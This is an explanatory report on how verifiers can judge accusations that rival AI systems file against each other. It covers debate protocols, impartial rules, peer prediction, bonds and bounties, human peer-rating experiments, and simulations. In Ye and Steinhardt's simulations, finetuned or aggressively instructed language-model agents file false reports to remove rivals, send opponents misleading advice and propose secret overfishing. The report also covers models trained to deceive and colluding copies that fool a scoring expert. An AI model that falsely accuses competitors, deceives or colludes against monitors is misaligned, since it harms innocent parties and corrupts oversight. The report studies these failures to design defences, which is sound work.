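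### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and marks the estimate as too high or too low. Its reward increases with the size of the error it exposes.

Suppose the prover has hidden one flaw among ten parts and neither side can locate it. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. On average, an estimator can beat a false argument using not much more computation than the prover.

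An honest prover is guaranteed a winning strategy only if its argument is stable. This means that if each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a small number. The protocol rejects true but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The researchers published a corrected version in July 2026 because their first definition of stability had caused an error in the main theorem.

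A system meant to prevent false accusations should require the reporter to prove a violation, rather than require the target to prove its compliance. Some true but delicate reports will fail as a result, but putting the burden on the target would penalise some innocent targets whose defence is delicate.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice makes a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and she says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks one of the two-thirds at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, she loses when Bob points out that a single error would overturn it.

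The measure of sensitivity, also written $\rho$, is 4 in the two-thirds example. If the argument has $d$ levels of claims and sub-claims, each run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least

$$\rho^{-d}$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, a single run has a one in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance. Checking every paper in a three-level argument with 99 parts at each step would take 970,299 checks. An honest Alice whose argument meets the sensitivity limit wins every run, so one loss exposes a false claim. Honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas in the 2025 protocol it held only on average.

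Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only put questions to human judges, without knowing how they reach their answers. This limit is a disadvantage for targets that have to show they did nothing wrong. "None of these million actions broke the rules" is false if any one of them did, so its sensitivity is a million, whereas "Action 412 broke the rules" has a sensitivity of 1, because the verifier can look at that action. Rules that require reporters to name a specific act would make the dispute much easier to settle. In the training-log example, a claim about a million entries was manageable only because the reporter could compute which half was false.

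### Judges who make mistakes

These guarantees describe how a trained system can win, but the system must first learn what the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that start without this knowledge and see only the verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn to give correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

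Wrong verdicts can also cause many further mistakes. On some problems, the best learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, $k$ wrong labels eventually add only about $k$ mistakes. This is a worst-case result, but it means a low error rate among verifiers doesn't guarantee a low rate of false reports from systems that learn from their verdicts.

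### How well debate fits rival monitors

In the debate game, a debater is rewarded only for winning. A competitor can also gain from the harm that the process itself does to the accused rival, so a false report can be worth filing even when a good debate makes it less likely to succeed. That harm grows if a debate takes longer than an ordinary review. A reporter that admits its mistake early gives up some of this gain, so it has a reason to keep arguing a case it knows it has lost.

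The parties' interests are also not exactly opposed if one can pay the other outside the debate. If a penalty would cost the target 100 and bring the reporter 11, the target could pay the reporter 50 to argue badly, and both would be better off. Irving and colleagues warn that debaters may collude if their game is not zero-sum.

The theory also assumes debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger one may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Training can ensure equal strength by making a system debate a copy of itself. A leading developer's system and a small competitor's agent would not be evenly matched.

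Most of the theory covers one accuser, but several rivals may accuse the same target. If each false report has a 5% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, ten reports have about a 40% chance of producing at least one penalty. To avoid any penalty, the target has to win all ten debates, and it has to pay for each defence. A verifier could make the first result binding on all other accusers, but then a firm friendly to the target could file first and lose on purpose. Irving and colleagues consider debates with many agents but expect these to be harder to train and judge, partly because the judge must assess individual statements instead of the debate as a whole.

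Trade secrets undermine the case for disclosure. An innocent target may refuse to show its training log because the log reveals how it built its model. If the penalty is 100 and the secret is worth 150, the target will accept the penalty. The verifier can then no longer treat silence as an admission. A rival may also file a false report just to force the log into the open. Even the halving procedure lets the reporter choose which parts of the log to examine, so repeated accusations could uncover much of it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows more generally that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate reveals or which outside goals a debater pursues through it.

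Keeping the log from the reporter would protect the secret, but the reporter then couldn't tell which totals were false. A possible compromise is to run a copy of the reporter's system in a sealed environment, let it read the log and argue there, release only the verdict and then delete the copy. Both firms would have to trust whoever ran that environment.

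## Theory of reporting rules that reward honesty

Debate helps a verifier judge a report after it is filed, while reporting rules can change what the reporter gains by filing it. In the earlier example, a rival gained 7 from a false report. A good rule turns that gain into a loss without deterring reports of real violations.

### Impartial rules

An agent may file a false report to protect itself. Suppose a platform suspends whichever agent receives the most reports. If agents A and B are tied for the most, A can avoid suspension by reporting B, whatever B has done.

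A rule is impartial if an agent's reports can never change its own outcome. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) study such rules for groups that choose a prizewinner from their own members. Their definition also covers choosing someone for an unwelcome task, so it applies to penalties too.

One way to make a rule impartial is to divide the agents into groups:

1. The platform assigns each agent to one of two groups at random. Say A, B and C land in one group and D, E and F in the other.
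2. It tosses a coin to decide which group the suspended agent will come from.
3. If the coin picks the group with A, B and C, the platform suspends whichever of them has the most reports from D, E and F. It ignores reports by members of the same group.

A's reports now affect only D, E and F, so A can't protect itself by accusing B. But the platform ignores much of the evidence. If only one agent saw the violation, its report counts about a quarter of the time, when the coin picks the violator's group and the witness is in the other one. Otherwise the platform has to suspend someone without any evidence.

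*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that this method selects agents with, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the best possible choice. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm) raises the guarantee to a half when the rule selects one agent, and no impartial rule can guarantee more.

A rule without randomness can't give this guarantee. Suppose A and B are the only agents, they accuse each other, and the rule suspends A. If B then withdraws its accusation, this can't change B's own outcome, so the rule must still suspend A, even though only B is now accused.

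These problems arise because the rule has to pick a fixed number of agents. Olckers and Walsh (2022) conclude in their survey, *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, that letting the number vary avoids many of them. A platform that judges each agent separately, using only other agents' reports, is already impartial. Impartiality is harder to achieve when agents must be compared, for example when a regulator has time to inspect only the most-reported firm.

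For rival AI systems, the main weakness is Holzman and Moulin's assumption that agents care about their own outcome and not about who else is chosen. But a firm whose closest competitor is D would much rather see D suspended than E. The platform could put direct competitors in the same group, where their reports on each other don't count, but it would then lose the reports of the firms that know most about the target.

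Impartiality also gives agents no reason to tell the truth. *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2010) describes an impartial way to divide a reward and warns that it is extremely open to collusion. An agent that gains nothing from honesty will lie for a very small bribe. Alon and colleagues prove that if a rule has to withstand even pairs of colluding agents, it can do hardly better than choosing at random.

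Olckers and Walsh describe another rule, from a model of criminal networks, that does reward accuracy. An investigator picks one suspect at random, asks it to name another, audits both, and fines only the worse offender. The suspect's best chance of avoiding the fine is to name the worst offender it knows. But an innocent suspect has little to fear whomever it names, so it could name its closest competitor.

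### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards reporters by comparing their reports with each other, so it can work even when nobody can check the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed it for product reviews and similar ratings.

Paying reporters simply for agreeing doesn't work. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a customer who has a bad experience still believes there is a 54% chance that the next customer will have a good one. If matching is all that pays, the customer will report a good experience. Their method instead uses the first report to calculate how likely each possible second report is. It then scores the first reporter by

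$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{second report} \mid \text{first report})$$

The unhappy customer's average score is −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one. The organiser can turn these scores into payments by multiplying them and adding a constant.

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give an example with two customers of a plumber. Their numbers also apply to two firms that inspect the same AI system. Suppose 80% of systems are compliant, and a compliant system looks clean to an inspector 90% of the time, while a noncompliant one looks clean 15% of the time. A firm that sees a problem then estimates a 61% chance that the other firm sees one too, while a firm that sees no problem estimates a 13% chance that the other firm sees one.

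The organiser pays the firms only if their reports match: 2.62 each for two accusations and 1.54 each for two clean reports. If the other firm is honest, the average payments are:

| What the firm saw | Reports a violation | Reports no violation |
|---|---|---|
| A problem | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| No problem | 0.34 | 1.34 |

Honesty pays 1 more than lying in both cases. However, if both firms accuse every system they inspect, each earns 2.62 every time, while two honest firms average 1.40. Neither firm can gain by becoming honest alone, because a mismatch pays nothing. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern of behavior in which the reports reveal nothing about the target. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names two main obstacles to using peer prediction: other equilibria may pay as much as honesty, and the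 organiser has to know the underlying probabilities in advance.

The payments must also outweigh what a firm gains outside the scheme. If a false accusation is worth 7 to a rival, an advantage of 1 for honesty won't stop it. Multiplying all payments by eight would deter a lone liar, who would then give up 8 in payments by lying, but it would also increase the reward for collusion. The organiser would pay each honest firm about 11 per inspection, and two firms that agreed to accuse everyone would earn about 21 each, on top of their gains from the targets' troubles.

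Jurca and Faltings try to prevent collusion by comparing each report with at least four others and giving a higher reward for matching all but one of them. Even a good product occasionally disappoints someone, so unanimous reports are suspicious. They acknowledge that no scheme can work if one party controls all the reporting identities. This is a serious problem with AI agents, which can very easily be copied or restarted under a new name, as Idowu and colleagues point out.

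Another approach is to make accuracy worth more than any bribe. Carvalho and Larson base each agent's reward partly on its grade from the others and partly on how well it predicts their grades. For six agents graded out of 10, their condition for resisting bribes requires the maximum reward for accurate predictions to be more than 50 points, five times the maximum grade.

The payments also don't necessarily show who is a good reporter. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) tested payment methods on simulated and real data from students grading each other's work. Payments under most existing methods tracked grading quality poorly, and the methods that tracked it best were very easy to game. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some methods both better at tracking quality and harder to game.

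### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert and which can be much smaller, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, with and without seeing another model's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ scores

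$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

This design reduces the reward for always accusing. Given the information that every model always alleges a violation, the expert can predict the next allegation without help, so the score is zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pool of models is large and varied.

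In one training experiment, researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

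The method also identified deceptive models more than 100 times the expert's size, while ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answers it sees, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

Collusion is still a problem. In a test with four copies of a model, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave deceptive answers higher scores once at least two of the copies were deceptive. An expert with 360 million parameters did better, and its results were mixed only when three of the four copies were deceptive. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether an advertisement is misleading is probably closer to the humanities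 than to mathematics.

These models answered questions and had no competitors to harm. The theory also counts a report as honest if the model believes it, even if it is wrong. If models from several developers misread a rule in the same way, they will predict each other's accusations well and earn high scores for accusing innocent targets.

### Random checks

A verifier that can establish the truth, but only with a lot of work, can check a random sample of reports. Suppose it checks one report in ten, and its checks are always right. If it penalises the target whenever it doesn't check, a false report succeeds 90% of the time. If the rival gains 100 when the target is penalised and 3 from process harm, and loses 1 by filing, a false report is worth 92 to it on average, before any penalty for lying. To deter the rival, that penalty would have to exceed 920, because it is imposed on only one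 false report in ten.

Ignoring unchecked reports is much safer. A false report then brings only process harm, and only one time in ten. This is worth 0.3 to the reporter, less than it loses by filing. However, nine out of ten reported violators escape. Penalties for violations could be ten times higher to make up for this, but any mistake by the verifier would then be worth ten times as much to a false reporter.

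The verifier can also save work by checking only the cases in which reports conflict, a method Olckers and Walsh describe. This works well if everyone has perfect information, but two honest reporters who are each right 90% of the time will disagree about 18% of cases if their errors are independent. The method also saves little work if one of the reports comes from the target, which will nearly always deny the accusation.

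Another method, originally for student grading, mixes cases the verifier has already checked into those under review. Suppose a firm reviews 100 transcripts of a rival's agents, and the verifier secretly knows that five are clean. If the firm invents violations in ten clean-looking transcripts at random, it has about a 42% chance of accusing at least one of those five. If it invents only one, the chance falls to 5%. Hidden test cases therefore work well against bulk fabrication but poorly against a single damaging accusation. They must also come from the rival's own records, because a firm could report honestly on everyone else and lie only about that rival.

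### Bonds and loser-pays rules

A bond is a deposit that the reporter forfeits if the verifier rejects its report. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the reporter lied, so a bond can be much smaller than a fine for lying. In the example with a gain of 7, a bond of 7.4 is enough to deter a false report, which fails 95% of the time. A fine would have to be more than 14, even if the verifier caught half of all false reporters. A rival with a true report, which succeeds 90% of the time, would lose an average of only 0.74 to the bond.

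Bonds are particularly useful with AI agents because an owner can escape a fine by abandoning the agent that owes it, but can't recover a deposit that way. Deterring the exaggerated report in the earlier example, which was worth 22 and failed 80% of the time, would take a bond of more than 27.5.

Under a loser-pays rule, a reporter whose accusation fails covers the target's defence costs. If the defence costs 10, a false reporter pays 9.5 on average, which is more than the gain of 7. The exaggerated report is still profitable because its author pays only 8, which is less than that report's gain. Unlike a bond that goes to the verifier, this payment compensates an innocent target for some of the process harm. But the target can also increase the payment by spending more on its defence. If a large developer spent 1,000, a rival with a 90% chance of winning would expect to pay 100, more than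 it stands to gain. A cap on recoverable costs would limit this.

### Bounties and auditors' pay

Reporters who don't compete with the target gain little from its punishment, so they may need a bounty for confirmed reports to give them a reason to look for violations. Idowu and colleagues suggest "shadow agents" that watch a market without taking part in it and are paid only for detecting misconduct. With a bounty of 50 and a 5% success rate, a false report would earn such an agent 2.5 on average and cost 1 to file. A bond of 1.6 would be enough to deter the agent from filing one, while the rival would need a bond of 7.4. This works only if the agent's owner doesn't compete in the market either.

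Idowu and colleagues warn against making rewards so high that reporting becomes the most profitable activity. They also note that watching others may distract an agent from its main job.

Paying professional auditors per violation has a different weakness, which is that auditors who deter violations have none to be paid for. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models auditors who choose whether to invest in good detection tools. AI companies see this choice before they decide whether to develop their systems safely. In one version, the tools cost the auditor 1, and the government pays 1.2 for each unsafe company the auditor catches. Companies that face a well-equipped auditor behave safely, so that auditor catches nobody and loses 1, while an auditor without the tools loses nothing. In the long run, auditors stop investing and companies go back to being unsafe.

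Bova et al. recommend paying auditors whether or not they find anything and taking the money back if they miss a violation. The well-equipped auditor then keeps its pay of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while the other auditor loses its pay when its clients' violations are discovered. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, many but not all auditors invested in the tools when safety mattered most. The scheme depends on a government that can discover what auditors missed. It also works badly if companies are unsafe regardless of who audits them, because even a well-equipped auditor misses 40% of violations and loses too much of its pay.

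False accusations don't feature in this model, and a penalty for missed violations can encourage them. An auditor who fears missing something will flag doubtful cases, much as Takáts's banks reported every transaction when fines were high. Suppose an auditor loses $M$ for a missed violation and $A$ for a false alarm. It should flag a system when the probability of a violation is above

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

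If $M$ is 90 and $A$ is 10, the auditor flags anything with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. If the auditor is a rival that gains 7 from any accusation, true or false, the threshold drops to 3%. Raising $A$ to about 18 would restore the threshold to 10%. If $A$ were 7 or less, the rival would flag every system.

### The chilling effect

The chilling effect is the loss of true reports because honest reporters fear a penalty for being wrong. Suppose the verifier penalises half of all reporters whose allegations are false, and the penalty is 15. The rival expects to lose 7.5 and gain 7, so it doesn't file. Now take an honest reporter with a 20% chance of being wrong, who gains 1 from reporting. Its expected penalty is

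$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 15 = 1.5$$

That is more than the benefit of 1, so the honest reporter stays silent, even though its report would be right 80% of the time. No other penalty solves the problem, because the penalty must be above 14 to stop the rival from filing and below 10 for the honest reporter to file.

A small bounty can make honest reporting worthwhile. If the honest reporter receives 0.7 for each confirmed report, its average benefit rises from 1 to 1.56, so it files. The same bounty adds only 0.035 to the average benefit of the rival's false report, which has just a 5% chance of success, so the rival is still better off staying silent. Reporters who are less sure of their facts or who fear retaliation would need a larger bounty.

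A verifier could also penalise competitors more heavily than bystanders. It would then need to know who has an interest in the case, and a firm could evade the rule by passing its accusation to a friendly third party.

### Penalising only deliberate lies

The penalty of 15 silences the honest reporter because it falls on mistakes as often as on lies. Let $r$ be the chance that a liar gets a penalty and $m$ the chance that an honest but mistaken reporter does. Let $w$ be the honest reporter's chance of being wrong, $b$ its benefit from reporting and $V$ the rival's gain from lying. Some penalty will stop the rival without silencing the honest reporter only if

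$$\frac{r}{m} > \frac{wV}{b}$$

In this example, liars must be more than 1.4 times as likely to be penalised as reporters who make honest mistakes. A rule that covers only reports the verifier can prove the reporter knew to be false might penalise 10% of lies and 2% of honest mistakes. A penalty of 100 would then lower the rival's expected payoff by 10 and the honest reporter's by 0.4, so only the honest reporter would file. The penalty has to be much larger than before because most liars avoid it.

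It may be easier to prove what an AI system knew than what a person knew. In the earlier case of the deleted safety tests, a log could show whether the reporting system opened the file in which two engineers approved the change. But using logs as evidence gives a rival a reason to keep its monitor away from such files. To prevent this, the rule could require reporters to make certain basic checks and treat skipping them like lying.

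A firm could also train a monitor to be too suspicious of competitors. The monitor's reports would be sincere, so the verifier would have to look for a pattern. If 60% of the monitor's accusations against competitors fail, compared with 10% of those against other firms, the difference is evidence of bias. A reputation score, which researchers have tested with AI reporters, could reduce the weight of the monitor's later reports without proof of intent.

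Exaggeration is harder to treat as a lie because the underlying act is real. One solution is to have reporters state how likely they think it is that the verifier will uphold the allegation. Miller and colleagues note that an organiser with its own means of checking can pay people for predicting what it finds. For example, the reporter could pay

$$K(y-x)^2$$

where $x$ is its stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the verifier upholds the allegation and 0 if it doesn't. A reporter that believes the probability is 30% but states 90% pays $0.36K$ more on average than if it had been honest. If the exaggeration is worth 7, a $K$ of 20 is enough to deter it.

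This lets an unsure reporter file a tentative report instead of choosing between an accusation and silence. But an honest report that states a probability of 30% still costs the reporter 4.2 on average when $K$ is 20, which means many bystanders would need compensation. A flat payment of 4.2 per report would attract people who file worthless allegations with a stated probability of zero and keep the money.

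## Experiments in which competitors judge or report each other

In economic models, a reporter files a false report whenever it gains from doing so. Real competitors might be more honest, or they might be unfair even when they gain nothing from it. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments where people compete for money while judging each other's work and, more recently, where AI agents compete while reporting each other's violations.

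### Counting a rival's envelopes

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to spend 30 minutes filling in and printing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and putting the letters inside. Each student then counted the envelopes in the other seven students' boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box between 0 and 1. An experimenter did the same. A US Postal Service letter carrier also counted and rated the envelopes, so the researchers could compare the students' reports with a neutral assessment.

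Under a piece rate, students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In a tournament, the most productive student in the room also won a 25-dollar bonus. In some tournaments only the experimenter's assessment affected pay. In others, pay depended on the average of all eight assessments, so students could improve their own chance of the bonus by marking everyone else down.

| Average per student | Piece rate | Bonus, experimenter decides | Bonus, rivals' reports count |
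|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes made | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Letter carrier's count, adjusted for quality | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Other students' count, adjusted for quality | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

Without a bonus, the students were, if anything, slightly generous to each other. When their reports helped decide who won, they credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did, an undercount of about a fifth.

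The students in the middle column gained nothing by marking each other down, yet they still took off about one envelope, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to an emotional reaction to competing. If that reaction was just as strong when the reports counted, it accounts for 47% of the marking down in that case, and strategy accounts for the rest. A rule that punishes only deliberate lies might not reduce the emotional part.

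Few students told outrageous lies, such as reporting that a rival had made no envelopes, which happened in nine of roughly 280 counts in the tournaments where reports mattered. Harsh quality ratings were much more common. The researchers estimated that a student would rate a rival who had made the same number of envelopes about 0.19 too low on the 0-to-1 scale. Students undercounted envelopes mainly when the rival was ahead of them, and typically reported a lead of four envelopes as a lead of three. If AI monitors behave similarly, exaggerated reports will be more common than fabricated ones, especially under rules that leave room for judgment.

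The expectation of unfair reports seems to have done at least as much damage as the reports themselves. When rivals' reports counted, only 60% of students expected the others to report their output correctly. Students in this tournament made 2.5 fewer envelopes than those in the other tournaments, and fewer even than those without a bonus. The estimated drop in quality-adjusted output disappears after controlling for each student's expectations. But the researchers asked about expectations only at the end of the session, so some students may have been making excuses for a poor result. If the effect is real, an AI developer that expects false accusations whatever it does will have less reason to spend money on following the rules.

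Carpenter and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2010. That version had 224 participants, according to Olckers and Walsh.

### Reviewing a rival's art

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) describes an experiment that varied how much a reviewer gained from a rival's failure. In the experiment, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to one of several exhibitions. Each round, they also anonymously reviewed three other pictures on a scale from 0 to 10. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for the artist.

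In one version, every displayed picture earned a fixed amount. In the other, the successful artists split the reward, so a reviewer who had submitted to the same exhibition stood to gain when another artist's picture was rejected. For example, if four artists would have shared $12, rejecting one raises the share of each of the other three from $3 to $4.

When artists shared the reward, reviewers gave lower scores to their direct competitors than to others. Olckers and Walsh note that reviewers treated the two groups alike when payments were fixed. One of the researchers writes in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation) that a "consistent number" of reviewers marked competitors down on purpose. Reviewers also agreed with each other less. When rival monitors disagree, a verifier can't assume that the case is difficult, because one of them may have more to gain.

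The researchers also had 620 outsiders rate the pictures. Judged by those ratings, reviewers who shared the reward rejected many more good pictures, while reviewers with fixed payments, who had nothing to gain from rejection, accepted more poor ones. If AI monitors show the same pattern, removing the competitive motive would reduce false reports but also let more violations pass.

### Promotion and false praise

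Both experiments were short and used small payments. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, studied people competing for something more valuable. They obtained records from a Chinese professional services firm where everyone in a department anonymously rated everyone else from 0 to 10. The records cover 153 employees and 7,778 ratings from 2010 to 2014.

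To qualify for promotion, an employee needed a rating in the top half of their level in the department and had to meet objective requirements such as attendance, project experience and time at the firm. The researchers could therefore see who had already met those requirements. They could then compare the ratings these employees got from colleagues of the same rank, who were competing for promotion, with the ratings they got from colleagues of other ranks. The table gives estimated differences from a baseline, which is the rating that an employee who had not yet met the requirements would get from someone of another rank.

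| Rater | Employee has not met the requirements | Employee has met them |
|---|---|---|
| Of another rank | 0 | +0.17 |
| Of the same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 |

Raters of other ranks gave higher marks to employees who had met the requirements, but raters of the same rank gave them lower marks.

Huang and colleagues describe this as discrimination against the more qualified competitors, but most of the distortion came from inflated ratings for people who weren't yet a threat. In the table, same-rank colleagues rated the more qualified competitors only about 0.06 lower than others did. Promotion depended on relative ratings, so raters could hurt a strong colleague by praising a weak one, without making a false accusation. An AI developer could similarly have its monitor overlook violations at small firms while scrutinising its main competitor. Checking each accusation would not reveal this, because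 every accusation might be true.

These are field records, not an experiment, and people of the same rank may see different sides of each other's work. But department heads, who weren't competing for the same promotions, agreed much more closely with raters of other ranks (a correlation of 0.83) than with raters of the same rank (0.52).

The bias had little effect on the overall ratings, which had a 0.98 correlation with the ratings from other ranks alone. When the researchers simulated promotions without same-rank ratings, the average chance of promotion barely changed, although some individuals' chances changed by several percentage points. Averaging limited the effect of the bias because people with no direct stake had most of the influence. On a platform where nearly every agent competes with every other, agents with no direct stake may not have most of the influence.

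Favoritism can also distort reports. Olckers and Walsh describe a field experiment by Hussam and colleagues in which 1,345 entrepreneurs in India ranked each other's businesses. When the rankings affected who received a grant, they became much less accurate, and the entrepreneurs ranked friends and family higher. A reporting system for AI would have to check for allies as well as rivals, such as when one company invests in another.

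### AI agents that can remove each other

These studies show that ordinary people bias their judgments of competitors. Language models may not do the same, since their behavior depends on how their developers train and instruct them. Ye and Steinhardt varied both the training and the instructions in their simulations of marketing, chatbots and fishing.

In each round of the marketing simulation, 64 simulated users look at all the posts, and each may vote for one. An agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. Agents see their own score and the most popular posts from the previous round. The rules forbid conduct such as deceptive claims and discrimination.

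The chatbot simulation pairs the agents at random each round and gives both members of a pair the same user request. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner earns one point. Agents see their last opponent's answer and a leaderboard. Their rules, adapted from OpenAI's policies, include ones on harmful content, privacy, deception and accuracy.

In the fishing simulation, the lake holds at most 3,000 fish. Each agent may take up to 100 per round, and its catch is its reward. The remaining fish then breed. If 20 agents all take the maximum from a full lake, they leave 1,000 fish, which grow to 1,200. The agents take all of these in the next round and the fishery collapses, ending everyone's rewards. Breeding adds at most 225 fish per round, so 20 agents can sustainably take about 11 each. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting, and every agent can see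 what the others caught.

Each simulation runs for up to 15 rounds. Agents may report as many others as they like without penalty, and in this version the system removes every reported agent. Agents see a list of those removed but not who reported them.

Half of the agents are "good" and half are "bad". The researchers made bad agents in two ways, both using Qwen3-Next-80B, a model with openly available weights. One way was to finetune the model (train it further) on 20,000 examples of insecure computer code and bad advice, such as harmful medical advice. None of the examples involved marketing, fishing or reporting, but earlier research had found that this kind of training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The corresponding good agents had the same amount of extra training on secure code and good advice, so extra training alone can't explain any difference between them.

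The other bad agents received instructions but no extra training. The mildest instructions told them to win at all costs but didn't mention the reporting system. A stronger version hinted that the enforcement system could remove rivals, and the most extreme told agents outright to use reports to remove rivals. The corresponding good agents received friendly instructions.

### Where the false reports appeared

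The finetuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones in all three simulations. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they also filed a much higher share of false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the system removed bad agents faster than good ones.

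Ye and Steinhardt measure how well removals separate violators from compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Bad agents | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on unrelated bad examples | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Also given hints about removing rivals | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
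| Told outright to use reports against rivals | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

In marketing and chatbots, telling agents to win at all costs raised their rate of false reports only modestly. Their rate matched that of the finetuned agents only when the instructions also hinted at abusing the system. In fishing, even the mildest instructions produced far more false reports than finetuning did. Agents reported each other so indiscriminately that most of them were gone within three rounds.

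The good agents faced the same competition and could also have gained from false reports, but they filed few. For these models, a competitive incentive wasn't enough to cause widespread abuse without bad training or aggressive instructions. In the experiments with people, by contrast, ordinary students marked each other down without encouragement. The result for the models is only partly reassuring, because a real company might tell its agent to "win at all costs" and can train it however it likes.

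Reporting also depended on the amount of bad training. In marketing, agents with only 1,000 training examples filed no reports. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, the bad agents' false reports increased, while the good agents filed more accurate ones. The main results also held when the researchers finetuned GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the same way.

### Were the false reports strategic?

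Ye and Steinhardt argue that the finetuned agents used reports strategically, because their behavior followed the incentives of each simulation. A marketing agent gains when any competitor disappears, whether or not that competitor broke a rule. A fishing agent loses most from agents that break the rules by overfishing, so a selfish agent benefits from reporting them accurately.

The agents' written reasoning supports this. The researchers used another AI model to search 896 marketing transcripts for reports that agents explicitly linked to their own competitive advantage. Bad agents made this link far more often than good ones. One bad agent planned to report an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Agents don't have to write down their motives, so there may have been more cases.

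But the contrast between fishing and the other simulations is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing a compliant fisher also leaves more fish for the rest, so a fully calculating agent would have reported every competitor. At most, the contrast shows that the finetuned agents reported the competitors that hurt them most.

Fishing violations are also easier to detect, because the agents see everyone's catch. A marketing agent sees only the top posts and a chatbot sees only its latest opponent's answer, so some false reports in those two simulations could be guesses made with little information. However, the rate of false reports stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number of marketing posts that agents saw from 4 to 16.

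The incentive to report opponents is less clear for chatbot agents than for marketing agents. A chatbot agent plays one match per round however many competitors remain, so removing an average opponent doesn't improve its chance of winning the next match. Removal helps only if the opponent was stronger than most, or if the agent cares about its place on the leaderboard. In early trials, chatbot agents rarely thought about reporting, so the researchers told all of them, good and bad, to consider how to improve their leaderboard ranking and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. The overall amount of reporting partly reflects this prompt, but the good agents' lower rate of false reports is still informative.

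Some bad agents also used private messages against competitors. In the fishing simulation, some agents proposed secret overfishing. In the chatbot simulation, a few sent opponents misleading advice meant to make their answers worse or break the rules. This could let an agent cause a violation and then report it truthfully. A verifier that looked only at the target's answer would uphold the report, so it would also need to see the messages between the two agents.

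### The number of competitors

Under the market-share formula, removing one of 16 equal competitors gives each survivor an extra 1/240 of the market, while removing one of 64 gives each only 1/4,032. Ye and Steinhardt ran the marketing and chatbot simulations with 16, 32 and 64 agents and found no clear difference in the rate of false reports. The fishing simulation, with 4 to 20 agents, also showed no clear trend.

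They offer two explanations. False reports may be worthwhile whenever the system allows them, or the models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition. The first fits the theory, because agents in these simulations gave up nothing by reporting and faced no penalty. Crowding might still have an effect if each report carried a fee. A useful follow-up would charge agents a small fee per report and test whether false reports disappear from the large groups first.

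### How far to trust the numbers

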